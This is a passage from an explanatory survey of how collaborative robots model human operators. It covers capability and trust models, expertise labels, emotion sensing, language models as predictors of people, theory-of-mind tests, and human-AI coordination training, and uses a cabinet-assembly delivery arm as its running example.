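The sum covers the possible outcomes, here success and failure. The last factor is the capability model, which uses counts as in the Beta example, or the more general Dirichlet distribution if there are more than two outcomes. The robot can reuse these counts in a new job with the same actions. To keep the calculation simple, TICC assumes that an action is equally likely to succeed in every situation, so "hang a glass door" and "hang a wooden door" would have to be separate actions.

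TICC also rewards the robot for giving the person an accurate idea of its abilities. For each action, it measures how much the person's estimate of the robot's success rate overlaps with the true rate. If the person thinks the robot succeeds half the time but it succeeds 80% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7. A perfect match scores 1. The robot can correct the person's estimate without failing at a real task, for example by hovering over an object to show that it can't pick it up.

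Lee and colleagues first tested TICC in a simulated shopping task. After five rounds of learning, it earned more reward over the next five than a standard planner that inferred intent but had no model of capability. They then recruited 28 people to fill shopping lists with a physical robot, and excluded four from the analysis for failing a consistency check. Only the person knew the list. The person couldn't take the corrosive cleaning fluid, and the robot couldn't pick up the sweets. Some cups had faults invisible in normal light, and the robot chose a good one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the person. An efficient team would therefore leave these cups and the cleaning fluid to the robot.

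People who worked with TICC scored higher over the last three of five rounds than those who worked with the standard planner, and they trusted the robot more afterwards. They were not clearly more likely to say the robot understood their abilities or intentions. The standard planner lacked both the capability models and the reward for informing the person, so the study can't show which of these helped.

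The method also depends on the robot observing whether each action succeeded. On the cabinet line, a hinge that comes loose a month later will not affect the worker's record unless somebody reports it.

### The trouble with "novice" and "expert"

It's easier for a deployer to enter a label such as "novice" or "expert" than to keep a separate record for every task. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, looked at how much such labels reveal. Twenty-seven people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels, and could step in once per tunnel by marking a place for it to go. The researchers classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced, based on self-reported experience.

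Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate or experienced people, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. The robot explored more of the tunnel with help from intermediate or experienced people than it did alone, but help from novices made no clear difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without anybody's help. Both the timing of the intervention and the area explored depended more on the tunnel than on experience, so two supervisors' records are hard to compare unless they faced similar problems.

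Self-rated confidence did not track experience. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, the averages out of ten were 7.0 for novices, 4.2 for the intermediate group and 6.8 for experienced people, so a robot that used confidence to measure skill would have grouped the novices with the experienced people.

Jiang and colleagues note that most systems classify people in advance and that these fixed labels may not match people's actual performance. A fixed label also can't reflect a recruit's improvement during the first week. They suggest that robots estimate expertise from behaviour during the work. Timing seems a promising cue, but it is harder to use outside an experiment. The researchers knew when each intervention was early because they had designed the robot's failures. On the cabinet line, the arm may be unable to distinguish a worker who pressed the stop button too early from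 one who prevented an accident.

Jiang and colleagues describe a system that identified its best users by how few interactions they needed to teach a robot. But the users also decided when the robot had done well enough, so a low count could reflect low standards rather than skill.

### Is the worker struggling or concentrating?

A skilled worker can perform badly when there is too much to attend to. To detect this, some systems monitor the operator's body as well as the results of the work. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used video of the face, heart signals and arm movements to estimate which of seven states an operator was in. The software adds up the probabilities of fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness. If the total stays above a threshold for a second, the robot takes over part of the movement.

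Thirty people used a pair of robot arms to put blocks in a cup, place test tubes in a rack, and insert a block into a tube. Ten worked without help, ten had help that did not depend on their emotional state, and ten had help that did. Afterwards, they watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt.

| | No help | Help that ignored emotional state | Help based on emotional state |
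|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of "focused" or "happy" | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Labels of fatigue, frustration, stress or sadness | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Mental workload in the first task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Mental workload in the second task (0–10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The people with help were more often focused or happy, but they reported a higher workload, especially in the first task. Liang and colleagues think this was because participants had to learn how to work with a machine that sometimes took over. Many watched the task so closely that they missed the messages announcing help, and some worked against the robot as a result. The groups were small and the workload figures are only descriptive, so differences between the people in each group could explain some of the gap. A company that introduces an assistant to reduce workload should still expect that workload may rise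 at first.

There is less evidence that reading people's emotions helped. The software's estimates matched people's own labels only 25.9% of the time. People were focused most of the time, so a program that always answered "focused" would probably have been right more often. Some people looked tense while concentrating happily, and others smiled when they were confused. The group whose help depended on these estimates reported the strongest sense of control, but it is hard to attribute this to the robot's emotion estimates when they were so inaccurate.

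For the delivery arm, the assembly plan may be a better guide to workload than the worker's face, because it shows which steps need close attention. It also requires no heart sensor and avoids the legal questions that come with monitoring workers' emotions.

### How far should the robot rely on the worker?

Some designers combine several of these measurements into a score for how far the robot should rely on a person. Researchers call this score artificial trust, though it is only a number the robot uses in planning. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies from 2013 to 2023 on models of robots' trust in people and people's trust in robots. Forty included a robot's trust in people, and 17 of those based it on task performance. Others used behavioural cues, how predictable the person was, or how likely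 they were to be capable of a task.

A worker's predictability may not reflect their capability. A veteran who assembles every cabinet in a different order may be hard to predict but never make a mistake. The robot arm may need to leave such a worker more space, but there is no reason for it to take over their tasks.

A common method is to weight each measurement and add up the results. Suppose one worker scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for speed, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, the first worker leads by 0.78 to 0.69. If the weights are swapped, the second leads by 0.81 to 0.62. The ranking therefore depends on the deployer's priorities, even though the arm may report it as a measurement of the workers.

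A score for each task is more useful than an overall one. Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps somebody lay a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot could offer to carry them and suggest that the person bring the cutlery. If the robot had only a low overall score for the person, it might take over the cutlery as well.

More than half of the 101 studies tested their models only in computer simulations, where the designer can decide exactly what counts as a failure. This is harder on a real assembly line, where a worker who takes a door off and hangs it again may be correcting a mistake or may have noticed that the cabinet was crooked. Vinanzi and colleagues recommend that the people being rated help decide which errors are meaningful and what data the robot may collect.

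### Helping without rating skill

A robot may not need to rate people if its job is only to help them steer. *Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that aims to work equally well for operators of different skill. The software learns to recover an expert's actions from recordings of the expert's movements with random noise added, so that it can also cope with an unsteady operator. It gives the most weight to key points in the movement, such as where the hand grasps or releases an object. Too little noise made the software copy the expert's personal style, and too much hid what the expert was trying to do.

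With Adaptor, the operator demonstrates all or part of a movement, and the robot completes the task. Eleven people tried the system on six tasks, including folding a shirt and taking the cap off a pen. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the participants different amounts of practice, and compared Adaptor with unaided control and an earlier form of assistance.

| Practice | Success without help | Success with earlier assistance | Success with Adaptor |
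|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 38% | 49% | 83% |
| 60 minutes | 62% | 71% | 90% |
| 120 minutes | 83% | 87% | 95% |

Adaptor helped people at every skill level, especially the least practised. It still made mistakes when an operator moved very differently from the expert, as an untrained novice might. People also felt less safe with it than with the other methods, because they couldn't intervene while the robot was finishing the task.

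This approach suits a worker who steers the arm by joystick, but the arm can't use it to choose who should hang the glass door. It also makes the company's records harder to interpret. People with two hours of practice succeeded 44 percentage points more often than those with half an hour when they worked without help, but only 11 points more often with Adaptor. A supervisor who saw only the assisted scores might leave a beginner in charge when the assistance was out of order, and the beginner's success rate could fall from 83% to 38%.

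## Can a language model supply the operator model ready-made?

On a recruit's first morning, the arm has no data on their performance or how they like to work. A pretrained language model could help fill this gap. It is trained on a huge amount of text, much of it about what people do and why, so it can produce plausible guesses about somebody it has no data on. A vision-language model can do the same from images as well as text. The arm's software could prompt such a model directly to infer what the worker wants, give it a written description of the worker first, or use its output as one part of a Bayesian estimate.

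### Asking the model directly

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model, FLAN-T5, questions about people. In one test, the models judged the appropriateness of robot actions such as vacuuming towards a group of people in a living room. Fifteen people had rated each scene on a five-point scale. Without training for the task, GPT-3.5 had a typical error of 0.74 points, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on such ratings.

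Zhang and Soh phrased their questions as multiple choice so that the software could read off the probability of each answer. GPT-3.5's probabilities were too concentrated on a few answers, while people's answers varied more. This kind of overconfidence could waste the arm's time. In the earlier example, fetching the right part saves 20 seconds, fetching the wrong one wastes 30, and asking first saves 15 on average. If the model assigns the bracket a probability of 0.95, fetching it seems to save an average of 17.5 seconds, so the arm fetches it without asking. But if the model is right only 80% of the time when it is that confident, fetching saves an average of just 10 seconds, which is less than the arm would have saved by asking.

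The models also made mistakes about space and numbers, and their answers depended on how the question was worded. Zhang and Soh suggest using language models to make task-level predictions about people, and combining them with other models that handle geometry and motion.

Newer systems can work from video. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes a vision-language model that watches a robot under remote control and infers both the operator's current action and the larger job it belongs to. For a cabinet worker steering the arm, these might be "reaching for a bracket" and "building the corner cabinet". The robot then uses the inferred job as an instruction and continues on its own. The system was trained and tested on a dataset of 6,600 labelled episodes. People spent 34.6% less time steering with it than with GPT-4o and 39.8% less than with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, which implies that they needed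 about 9% more time with Luna than with GPT-4o. That difference may be chance, since each model had only five trials per task, but there is no sign that the newer general-purpose model had matched the specially trained one.

### Describing the operator in the prompt

A deployer can describe a particular worker to the model in ordinary language. For example, the deployer might write that the worker has ten years' experience, likes to receive parts one at a time, and was off shift when the bracket bin moved. This takes a minute to write, and the worker can read it and point out mistakes.

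Zhang and Soh's second test used information of this kind. The prompt gave a person's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they trusted a robot to do various tasks, and described what they had then seen it do. For example, someone who had given the robot a 6 for avoiding obstacles might have watched it fail to avoid moving people. The language model had to predict the person's next ratings. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as a model built for this purpose, while FLAN-T5 was clearly worse.

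In an experiment with 65 people, a robot used a language model's predictions of trust to plan how to pass utensils. The resulting plan was reasonable and reduced people's excessive trust in the robot. However, some participants based their judgements on the objects' physical characteristics, which the model did not take into account. A written description of a worker is likely to leave out similar details, such as the worker's difficulty gripping glass doors.

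A description can also go out of date. "Was off shift when the bin moved" is useful only until the worker sees where the bin is now, so the arm's software would have to update the text as it observes the worker. Wording can also affect the answer, so the deployer should try several versions of each description. If the arm holds every door for a "beginner" but none for "someone who started on Monday", its behaviour depends more on the deployer's choice of words than on the worker.

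### A language model inside a Bayesian estimate

A language model can supply either the prior or the likelihood when a robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a goal.

*Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model for the prior. The operator states the mission, a vision system finds the objects in view, and the models score how relevant each object is. If the mission is to fit a cabinet door, hinges would start with a higher probability than shelf pegs. The robot combines the scores with evidence from the operator's behaviour and takes over once its confidence passes a threshold. As with a developer's constraints, the scores should never set a probability to exactly zero.

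*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the likelihood. A robot and a person take turns building a small structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. Neither can see the other's picture, so the robot has to work out the person's picture from what the person does and says.

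The software estimates the person's goal in four steps:

1. It lists the pictures the person might have and gives each a probability.
2. For each picture, the language model predicts what a person with that goal would plausibly do next, given the structure as seen from the person's side.
3. The language model compares these predictions with what the person has done, and scores how well they fit.
4. The software uses the scores as likelihoods in Bayes' rule to update the probability of each picture.

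A noisily rational model would have to calculate the value of each action under each goal, which could mean solving a separate planning problem for every goal. The language model uses general knowledge instead. This could help the delivery arm when the worker isn't walking anywhere. Suppose a bracket, a hinge, a panel and a tape measure are equally likely, and the worker picks up a drill. If the language model scores the fit at 0.8 for the bracket, 0.4 for the hinge and 0.2 for each of the others, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

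These scores are rough judgements, and nobody has checked that they behave like real probabilities. Mangalindan and colleagues list better-calibrated estimates as future work. The software may also count evidence twice, because the comparison in step 3 covers the person's whole history. If each of two actions favours the bracket over the panel by 2 to 1, the odds should be 4 to 1. But if the software multiplies its previous odds of 2 to 1 by a score for both actions, it gets 8 to 1. It should either score only the newest action or start again from the original probabilities each time.

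Once the robot has an estimate, a language model chooses the next subgoal and proposes a move. An ordinary program then checks that the piece is available, fits in the workspace, does not overlap another piece and has something to rest on. If the move fails this check, the program returns the reason and the language model proposes another. The check ensures that the move is physically possible but does not assess whether it is a good one.

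Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. One used the full system, one used the same language-model planner without the goal estimate, and one used a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated partner. The language model was GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose to limit cost and delay.

| | Full system | No goal estimate | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
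| Average steps | 5.2 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| People who finished | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average trust score afterwards (68.6 before) | 84.9 | 81.1 | 57.1 |

The four people who did not finish with the reinforcement-learning robot gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its average of 10.2 steps does not measure completion time. Comparing the two language-model versions is a better test of the goal estimate, but they differed by 1.2 steps and about 4 points of trust among five people, which could easily be chance. The average probability of the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose at both updates, but there were only four candidates, and the correct one was always among them.

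Simulations suggest that the human partners were responsible for much of the teams' success. When language-model planners controlled both partners, they finished the task within 15 steps in only 6 of 10 trials. Two reinforcement-learning policies paired together finished every time, in five steps on average, yet the same kind of policy did badly with people. A language-model planner paired with a reinforcement-learning policy never finished. Success with one type of partner therefore did not reliably predict success with another.

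A fixed list of four goals would not suit a kitchen or a workshop that takes custom orders. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines what a person says with what they do to infer goals that may be new to the robot. In its example, a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, so the robot fetches pasta. Several pasta dishes are still possible, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white. It asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

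### Do the models understand what people can see?

Some researchers doubted early on that language models could reason about minds. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked whether the apparent ability was an illusion. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the second-order question of how a person watching a robot would interpret its behaviour. In one of the 20 situations, a robot that has to deliver a block to its left or right picks it up and steps left. The model had to say whether an observer could tell where the robot was going.

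GPT-4's answers to the plain questions were similar to those of 100 human participants. But when Verma and colleagues added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. It also did worse when the prompt mentioned an irrelevant label on the robot. A robot arm that relied on such a model might use a careful movement to signal its approach to a worker whose back was turned.

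People did much better with these changes, but their test was easier. Twenty people watched a video of the block-carrying robot, and 75% chose "can't say" when the robot was blurred. They could see that the view was blocked, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what this meant for somebody else. A version of GPT-4 that could process images also received frames from the video. It reported that it could not see the robot but still answered the main question wrongly.

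Newer models do better than this on written tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models trained to reason before they answer cope better with altered questions. It attributes most of the improvement to models being more capable in general, and part of it to reasoning that helps them use abilities they already had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models match people on static tests of theory of mind. It adds that the link between a model's representation of beliefs and its planning is still brittle, and often depends on explicitly telling the model to consider what others think.

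### Answering well and acting well

Besides answering questions about what the worker knows, an arm must decide whether to speak, fetch something or stay out of the way. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, but changes of context affected its performance more than theirs. Wrong answers to questions about beliefs predicted failure in the matching task for some models, but not for GPT-5.

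*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' answers with their actions in a simulated house. Teams of agents had to move and check objects, but each agent had private information, could enter only some of the rooms and could send only a few messages. Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. The table gives the averages for four of the seven models.

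| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions right | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where models often correctly identified what their teammates knew but failed to act on it. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts. However, the researchers generated these tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed, so the low completion rates are unsurprising. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering questions. This result and GPT-5's suggest that a quiz about beliefs is a poor way to choose a model for the arm, whether the score is high or low.

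The researchers examined 40 failures, of which 37 were breakdowns in coordination. In seven cases, an agent had a fact that a teammate needed but shared it only after the teammate had acted on a wrong guess. In eight others, an agent did the physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it was aware of it.

Timing was also the main difficulty in *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). A robot in a simulated home had to help when a false belief or an unstated goal was hindering a person, and otherwise stay silent. For instance, it should fetch an apple from the refrigerator only after a person has looked for it in the wrong place. GPT-5.4 stayed silent in 99.5% of the episodes where nobody needed help, but stepped in at the right time in only 10.6% of the episodes where somebody did. It completed 3.8% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro never stepped in at the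 right time.

Zhang and colleagues then built a system that keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it to be, like the two maps of the household robot described earlier. Part of the software decides at each moment whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. The system stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes where it needed to, and completed 14.4% of the tasks. Without the table, it completed none. The system also had rules drawn from earlier successes and failures in the same kind of scenario, which GPT-5.4 did not have. Without those rules, it completed only 3.1% of the tasks.

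Asking a language model to predict its partner's actions can make it perform worse. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,000 household tasks run with a robot and a simulated person, each controlled by a language model. The models tested were two Llama 3.1 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Letting each partner see what the other was doing reduced wasted effort with every model. Making the model predict the partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Even with full information about the objects in the house, the Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time.

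This seems to conflict with the block-building study, where estimating the person's goal may have helped. One likely reason is that the block-building robot did not know what the person was trying to build, while both partners in the household tasks had the same instructions. If the worker always follows the parts list, predicting the next step gives the arm little new information and can introduce errors.

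Talking about a partner does not guarantee good teamwork either. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* reports a colour-matching game in which each of two agents had a tool that the other lacked, so they had to divide the work. Qwen3-Coder planned around its partner most often but completed only 50% of its sessions. MiniMax-M2 showed the least awareness of its partner and completed 96%. GLM-4.6 completed 98%, and the researchers chose it to play with 27 people, who mostly rated it well. Statements that attributed mental states to a partner were the rarest of the five behaviours studied, although the automatic detector mainly recognised such statements when they were about emotions. Because people played only with GLM-4.6, their ratings cannot show whether any modelling of the partner improved the game.

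Smaller models have more basic problems. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models with at most 15 billion parameters. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Telling the models to consider the other agent's beliefs did not reliably change what they did. A system with a separate module for beliefs succeeded in every condition. A deployer who wants to run a small model on the arm should therefore probably add an explicit record of the worker's beliefs.

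OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these embodied tests, so the exact scores are probably out of date. It is less clear whether the newer models are also better at deciding when to help, because GPT-5's good results came from a different kind of task.

### Is a language model fast enough?

The joystick system described earlier recalculated its action 50 times a second, but a large language model may take seconds to answer. If it takes three seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second will have covered 4.8 metres and may already be at the bin. In the block-building study, the robot updated its goal estimate only once every two turns, even with a small model. Some players of the colour-matching game praised GLM-4.6's quick responses, but others complained of delays.

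Calling the model less often reduces computation. Zhang and colleagues' system used about 4,500 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per episode, half as many as GPT-5.4, because it skipped the computationally heavy reasoning when nothing relevant had changed. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, argue for a different kind of model. They say models that predict the next word or pixel use capacity on details that don't matter for planning, and sometimes produce plans that won't work. They propose training robots to learn a "mental world model" of the user instead.

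The delivery arm could avoid much of the delay by running the language model in advance. While the worker is fastening a panel, the model has a minute or more to predict what they would do next if they needed a bracket, a hinge or a tape measure. When the worker puts the screwdriver down, a simple program can compare their movements with those predictions in a fraction of a second. The sensors and the safety controller still have to set the stopping distance, because a language model is too slow to do it.

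## Should the robot assume an operator who reasons, or only learn to predict one?

The arm's designer has to decide how much to assume about the worker, whether the predictions come from a formula, a neural network or a language model. One option is to assume that the worker is pursuing a goal, so the software only has to learn which goal. The other is to train a black-box predictor on recordings. The first approach should need less data if the assumption is roughly right. The second can represent behaviour that serves no goal, but only if the recordings contain it.

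Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches in their driving simulations, along with a robot that had no separate model of the person.

### Merging in front of another driver

In the simulation, a robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. A second car, with a simulated human driver, starts behind it in the middle or left lane. The robot can let this car pass and merge behind it, or merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns more reward because the robot makes faster progress. The delivery arm has a similar choice when the worker is standing in the aisle. It can wait at the rack, or set off slowly and rely on the worker to make room.

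The robot with no model of the driver learned by trial and error, while the black-box version chose the plan with the best result according to a neural network's predictions. The third robot assumed that the driver maximises a reward, based on features such as progress along the road, distance from the robot and position in the lane. It learned the weights θ on these features by inverse reinforcement learning. To predict the driver, it worked out which actions would serve the driver best, given the robot's own plan:

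u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_H, u_R; θ)

Here u_R is the robot's plan, u_H is the driver's, and R_H is the driver's total reward over the next few steps. The robot then looked for the u_R that would turn out best once the driver responded to it. Swamy and colleagues use the term "theory of mind" only for this third design.

In the first experiment, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the third design assumes, with the same features and the same way of planning. The aim was to measure that design's advantage in the best possible case.

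### Why the predictor never learned that the driver would make room

Both models of the driver were first trained on recordings of somebody driving alone, which contain no reactions to other cars. After this training, the robot that assumed the driver had a reward function could already merge in front of the driver. Its designers had included distance from other cars among the reward's features, and that feature had a nonzero weight, so the model predicted that the driver would slow down to avoid a collision. The neural network had no such feature and was trained only on a driver whose movements had nothing to do with the robot. It therefore predicted that the driver would not slow down, and the robot using it waited.

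More data did not necessarily help the network. Swamy and colleagues first added recordings of the driver reacting mildly to a nearby robot that kept a constant speed. The reward model improved with this data, but the network did not learn to expect the stronger reaction that a merge would cause. They then let the network drive the robot to collect more data. The robot always waited, so the driver never had to make room, and the new recordings contained no example of it.

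The network matched the reward model only when the researchers trained it on recordings from a robot that could already predict the driver's response and merged in front. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data. A real robot could not collect such recordings, because it would first need to be able to predict that response. Recordings of people merging in front of one another might work instead.

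The robot without a model of the person needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse. This was partly because it had to learn how cars move, which was built into the other two robots.

The delivery arm could get stuck in the same way. Suppose waiting for the worker to leave the aisle takes 8 seconds. Setting off slowly takes 2 seconds if the worker makes room and 12 if the arm has to back out again, so it is faster on average if the worker makes room more than 40% of the time. If the arm's initial estimate is 10%, the expected time for setting off is 11 seconds, so the arm always waits. If the worker would actually make room 80% of the time, waiting loses an average of 4 seconds per trip, and the arm never collects the data that would correct its estimate. If the initial estimate is Beta(1, 9), six attempts in which the worker makes room would raise it to 7/16, or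 0.44, and the arm would then start setting off by itself. Someone has to make the arm carry out those six attempts while keeping the required stopping distance.

This problem comes from exploration as much as from black-box models. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model could also have got stuck if it had started with different weights and its recordings had shown no reactions to the robot.

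### Drivers who break the assumptions

Real people will not match the designer's assumptions exactly, so the researchers also built eight drivers who violated those assumptions. One could not see into blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one swerved out of a lane as soon as the robot turned slightly towards it. Others had different preferences, such as gentler steering or a dislike of cars in their blind spot. A panicky driver stopped whenever another car came close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot.

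The reward model did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data of the right kind, the black-box model matched it for most of them, but never did better. This is surprising, because a model that can learn anything should eventually outperform one with wrong assumptions.

Swamy and colleagues found that the reward model's wrong predictions happened to help. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they did, which made merging in front seem worthwhile. Merging in front of such a driver was not worthwhile over the few steps that the robot's planner looked ahead, but it earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction made up for the planner's short horizon.

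A similar thing could happen in the aisle. Suppose the arm plans only 5 seconds ahead. Setting off early delays the worker by 3 seconds, because they have to squeeze past, but saves 10 seconds once the part arrives, more than 5 seconds later. With an accurate prediction, the arm counts only the delay and stays at the rack. If it wrongly predicts that the worker will step aside at once, it sets off and saves 7 seconds overall. But if early arrival saved only 1 second, the same mistake would lose 2. Planning further ahead would be more reliable than depending on the mistake.

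The researchers also trained models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones. The reward model generally transferred better. Three of the changes made the driver slower, which made merging in front even easier, and the reward model kept predicting that the merge would work. The black-box model predicted these drivers badly because their behaviour differed from its training data. Both models did about as well as before on the driver who disliked cars in their blind spot and the one who swerved early. The equivalent on the cabinet line would be a recruit who replaces a veteran, walking more slowly and reaching for parts differently but still wanting the next part.

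These results come from one task with simulated drivers, and they depend heavily on the task. In an earlier version, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the driver to move out of its lane. Almost any prediction led to the right plan, so accuracy hardly mattered. Swamy and colleagues then designed the merging task so that influence on the driver would matter, and their reward model represents that influence from the start. They expect that black-box models would usually perform better with enough suitable data. Tests on eight simulated drivers also cannot show how much harm a wrong assumption can do in the worst case, which requires formal analysis.

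### Practising with a copy of a person

Experiments with real people have mostly used a cooking game based on the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a small kitchen, put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. They score as a team and can easily block each other. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether an AI player benefits from having any model of people.

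Game-playing programs often learn by self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. For example, a program that expects 3 points against a perfect opponent might get 7 when the opponent slips. In a cooperative game, a partner who doesn't play perfectly can lower the program's score, for example from an expected 8 points to 1. Programs trained by self-play also develop conventions that human partners don't know. In one kitchen game, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner was filling the bottom one.

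Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used behavioural cloning to train a network to imitate the players. The AI used this clone, a black-box predictor, only as a training partner and didn't consult it during games.

Sixty people each played with one of three AI partners. The partner trained with the clone scored highest in three of the kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. For instance, they learned to stay out of the way of a partner that always carried soup by the same route. The clone imitated people poorly in two kitchens, which may be why the AI trained with it did less well there.

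The same clone could also do harm. The researchers gave it to a planning program, which chose its moves by calculating what the clone would do next. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when the partner was a clone of other players. A delivery arm that plans around a slightly wrong predictor could likewise keep repeating a manoeuvre that never works, so it should have a rule for giving up.

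The clone's success may have another explanation. Clones behave more erratically than programs trained by self-play, so the AI may have benefited simply from meeting more varied situations, whether or not they resembled human play. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might make up most of the difference without human data.

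### Practising with many strangers

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tested this possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 programs separately by self-play, so that each developed its own conventions. They saved a copy of each at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 practice partners ranging from unskilled to expert. A new AI then learned to work with all of them, and because the partners were fixed, it had to adapt to them. The researchers call the method Fictitious Co-Play.

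In an online study, 114 people played with AI partners trained in different ways. Partners trained with Fictitious Co-Play produced the highest scores, and people preferred them to every alternative, including an AI that had practised with a model imitating human players. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck.

The less skilled practice partners were essential. When Strouse and colleagues removed these early copies, the average number of soups delivered fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. A company that trains its robot arm in simulation should therefore include simulated workers who hesitate, drop things and walk to the wrong bin.

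This is good evidence that varied practice can replace human data in this game, but weaker evidence that human data is useless. The clone learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. More recordings, or several clones of different people, might have produced a stronger baseline.

Fictitious Co-Play also assumes that everyone wants the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives a counterexample in which a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. The AI still adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding practice partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score. So the AI may not need to reason about a person's preferences during the game, but its designers need to think about them beforehand. If the arm has practised only with simulated workers who hang the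 doors last, it could fill the bench with panels while the real worker is trying to hang a door.

### The latest cooking studies

Most of these programs are trained and tested in the same kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained the AI to predict the kitchen's state one step later. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so learning about the partner could improve the AI's predictions, though the training didn't explicitly require it to represent goals or beliefs.

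Seventy-three people played with six AI partners in two kitchens. The new method scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in both. People also rated it the most adaptable. None of the six had trained with a model built to imitate people, so the study does not show how the method compares with one that uses human data.

The researchers then applied a simple classifier to the numbers inside the trained network. The classifier could tell whether the network's partner was a program from the early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When people played, the classifier's estimate loosely matched how much experience they reported. The AI also acted differently with different partners. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, since the partner would probably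 add another. With a less skilled partner, it used the onion to fill a different pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

A black-box predictor can therefore develop something like a capability model. But the deployer cannot easily read or correct this model, and Zhang and colleagues say that it captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next. So the delivery arm might adapt its pace to a recruit but still bring the wrong part.

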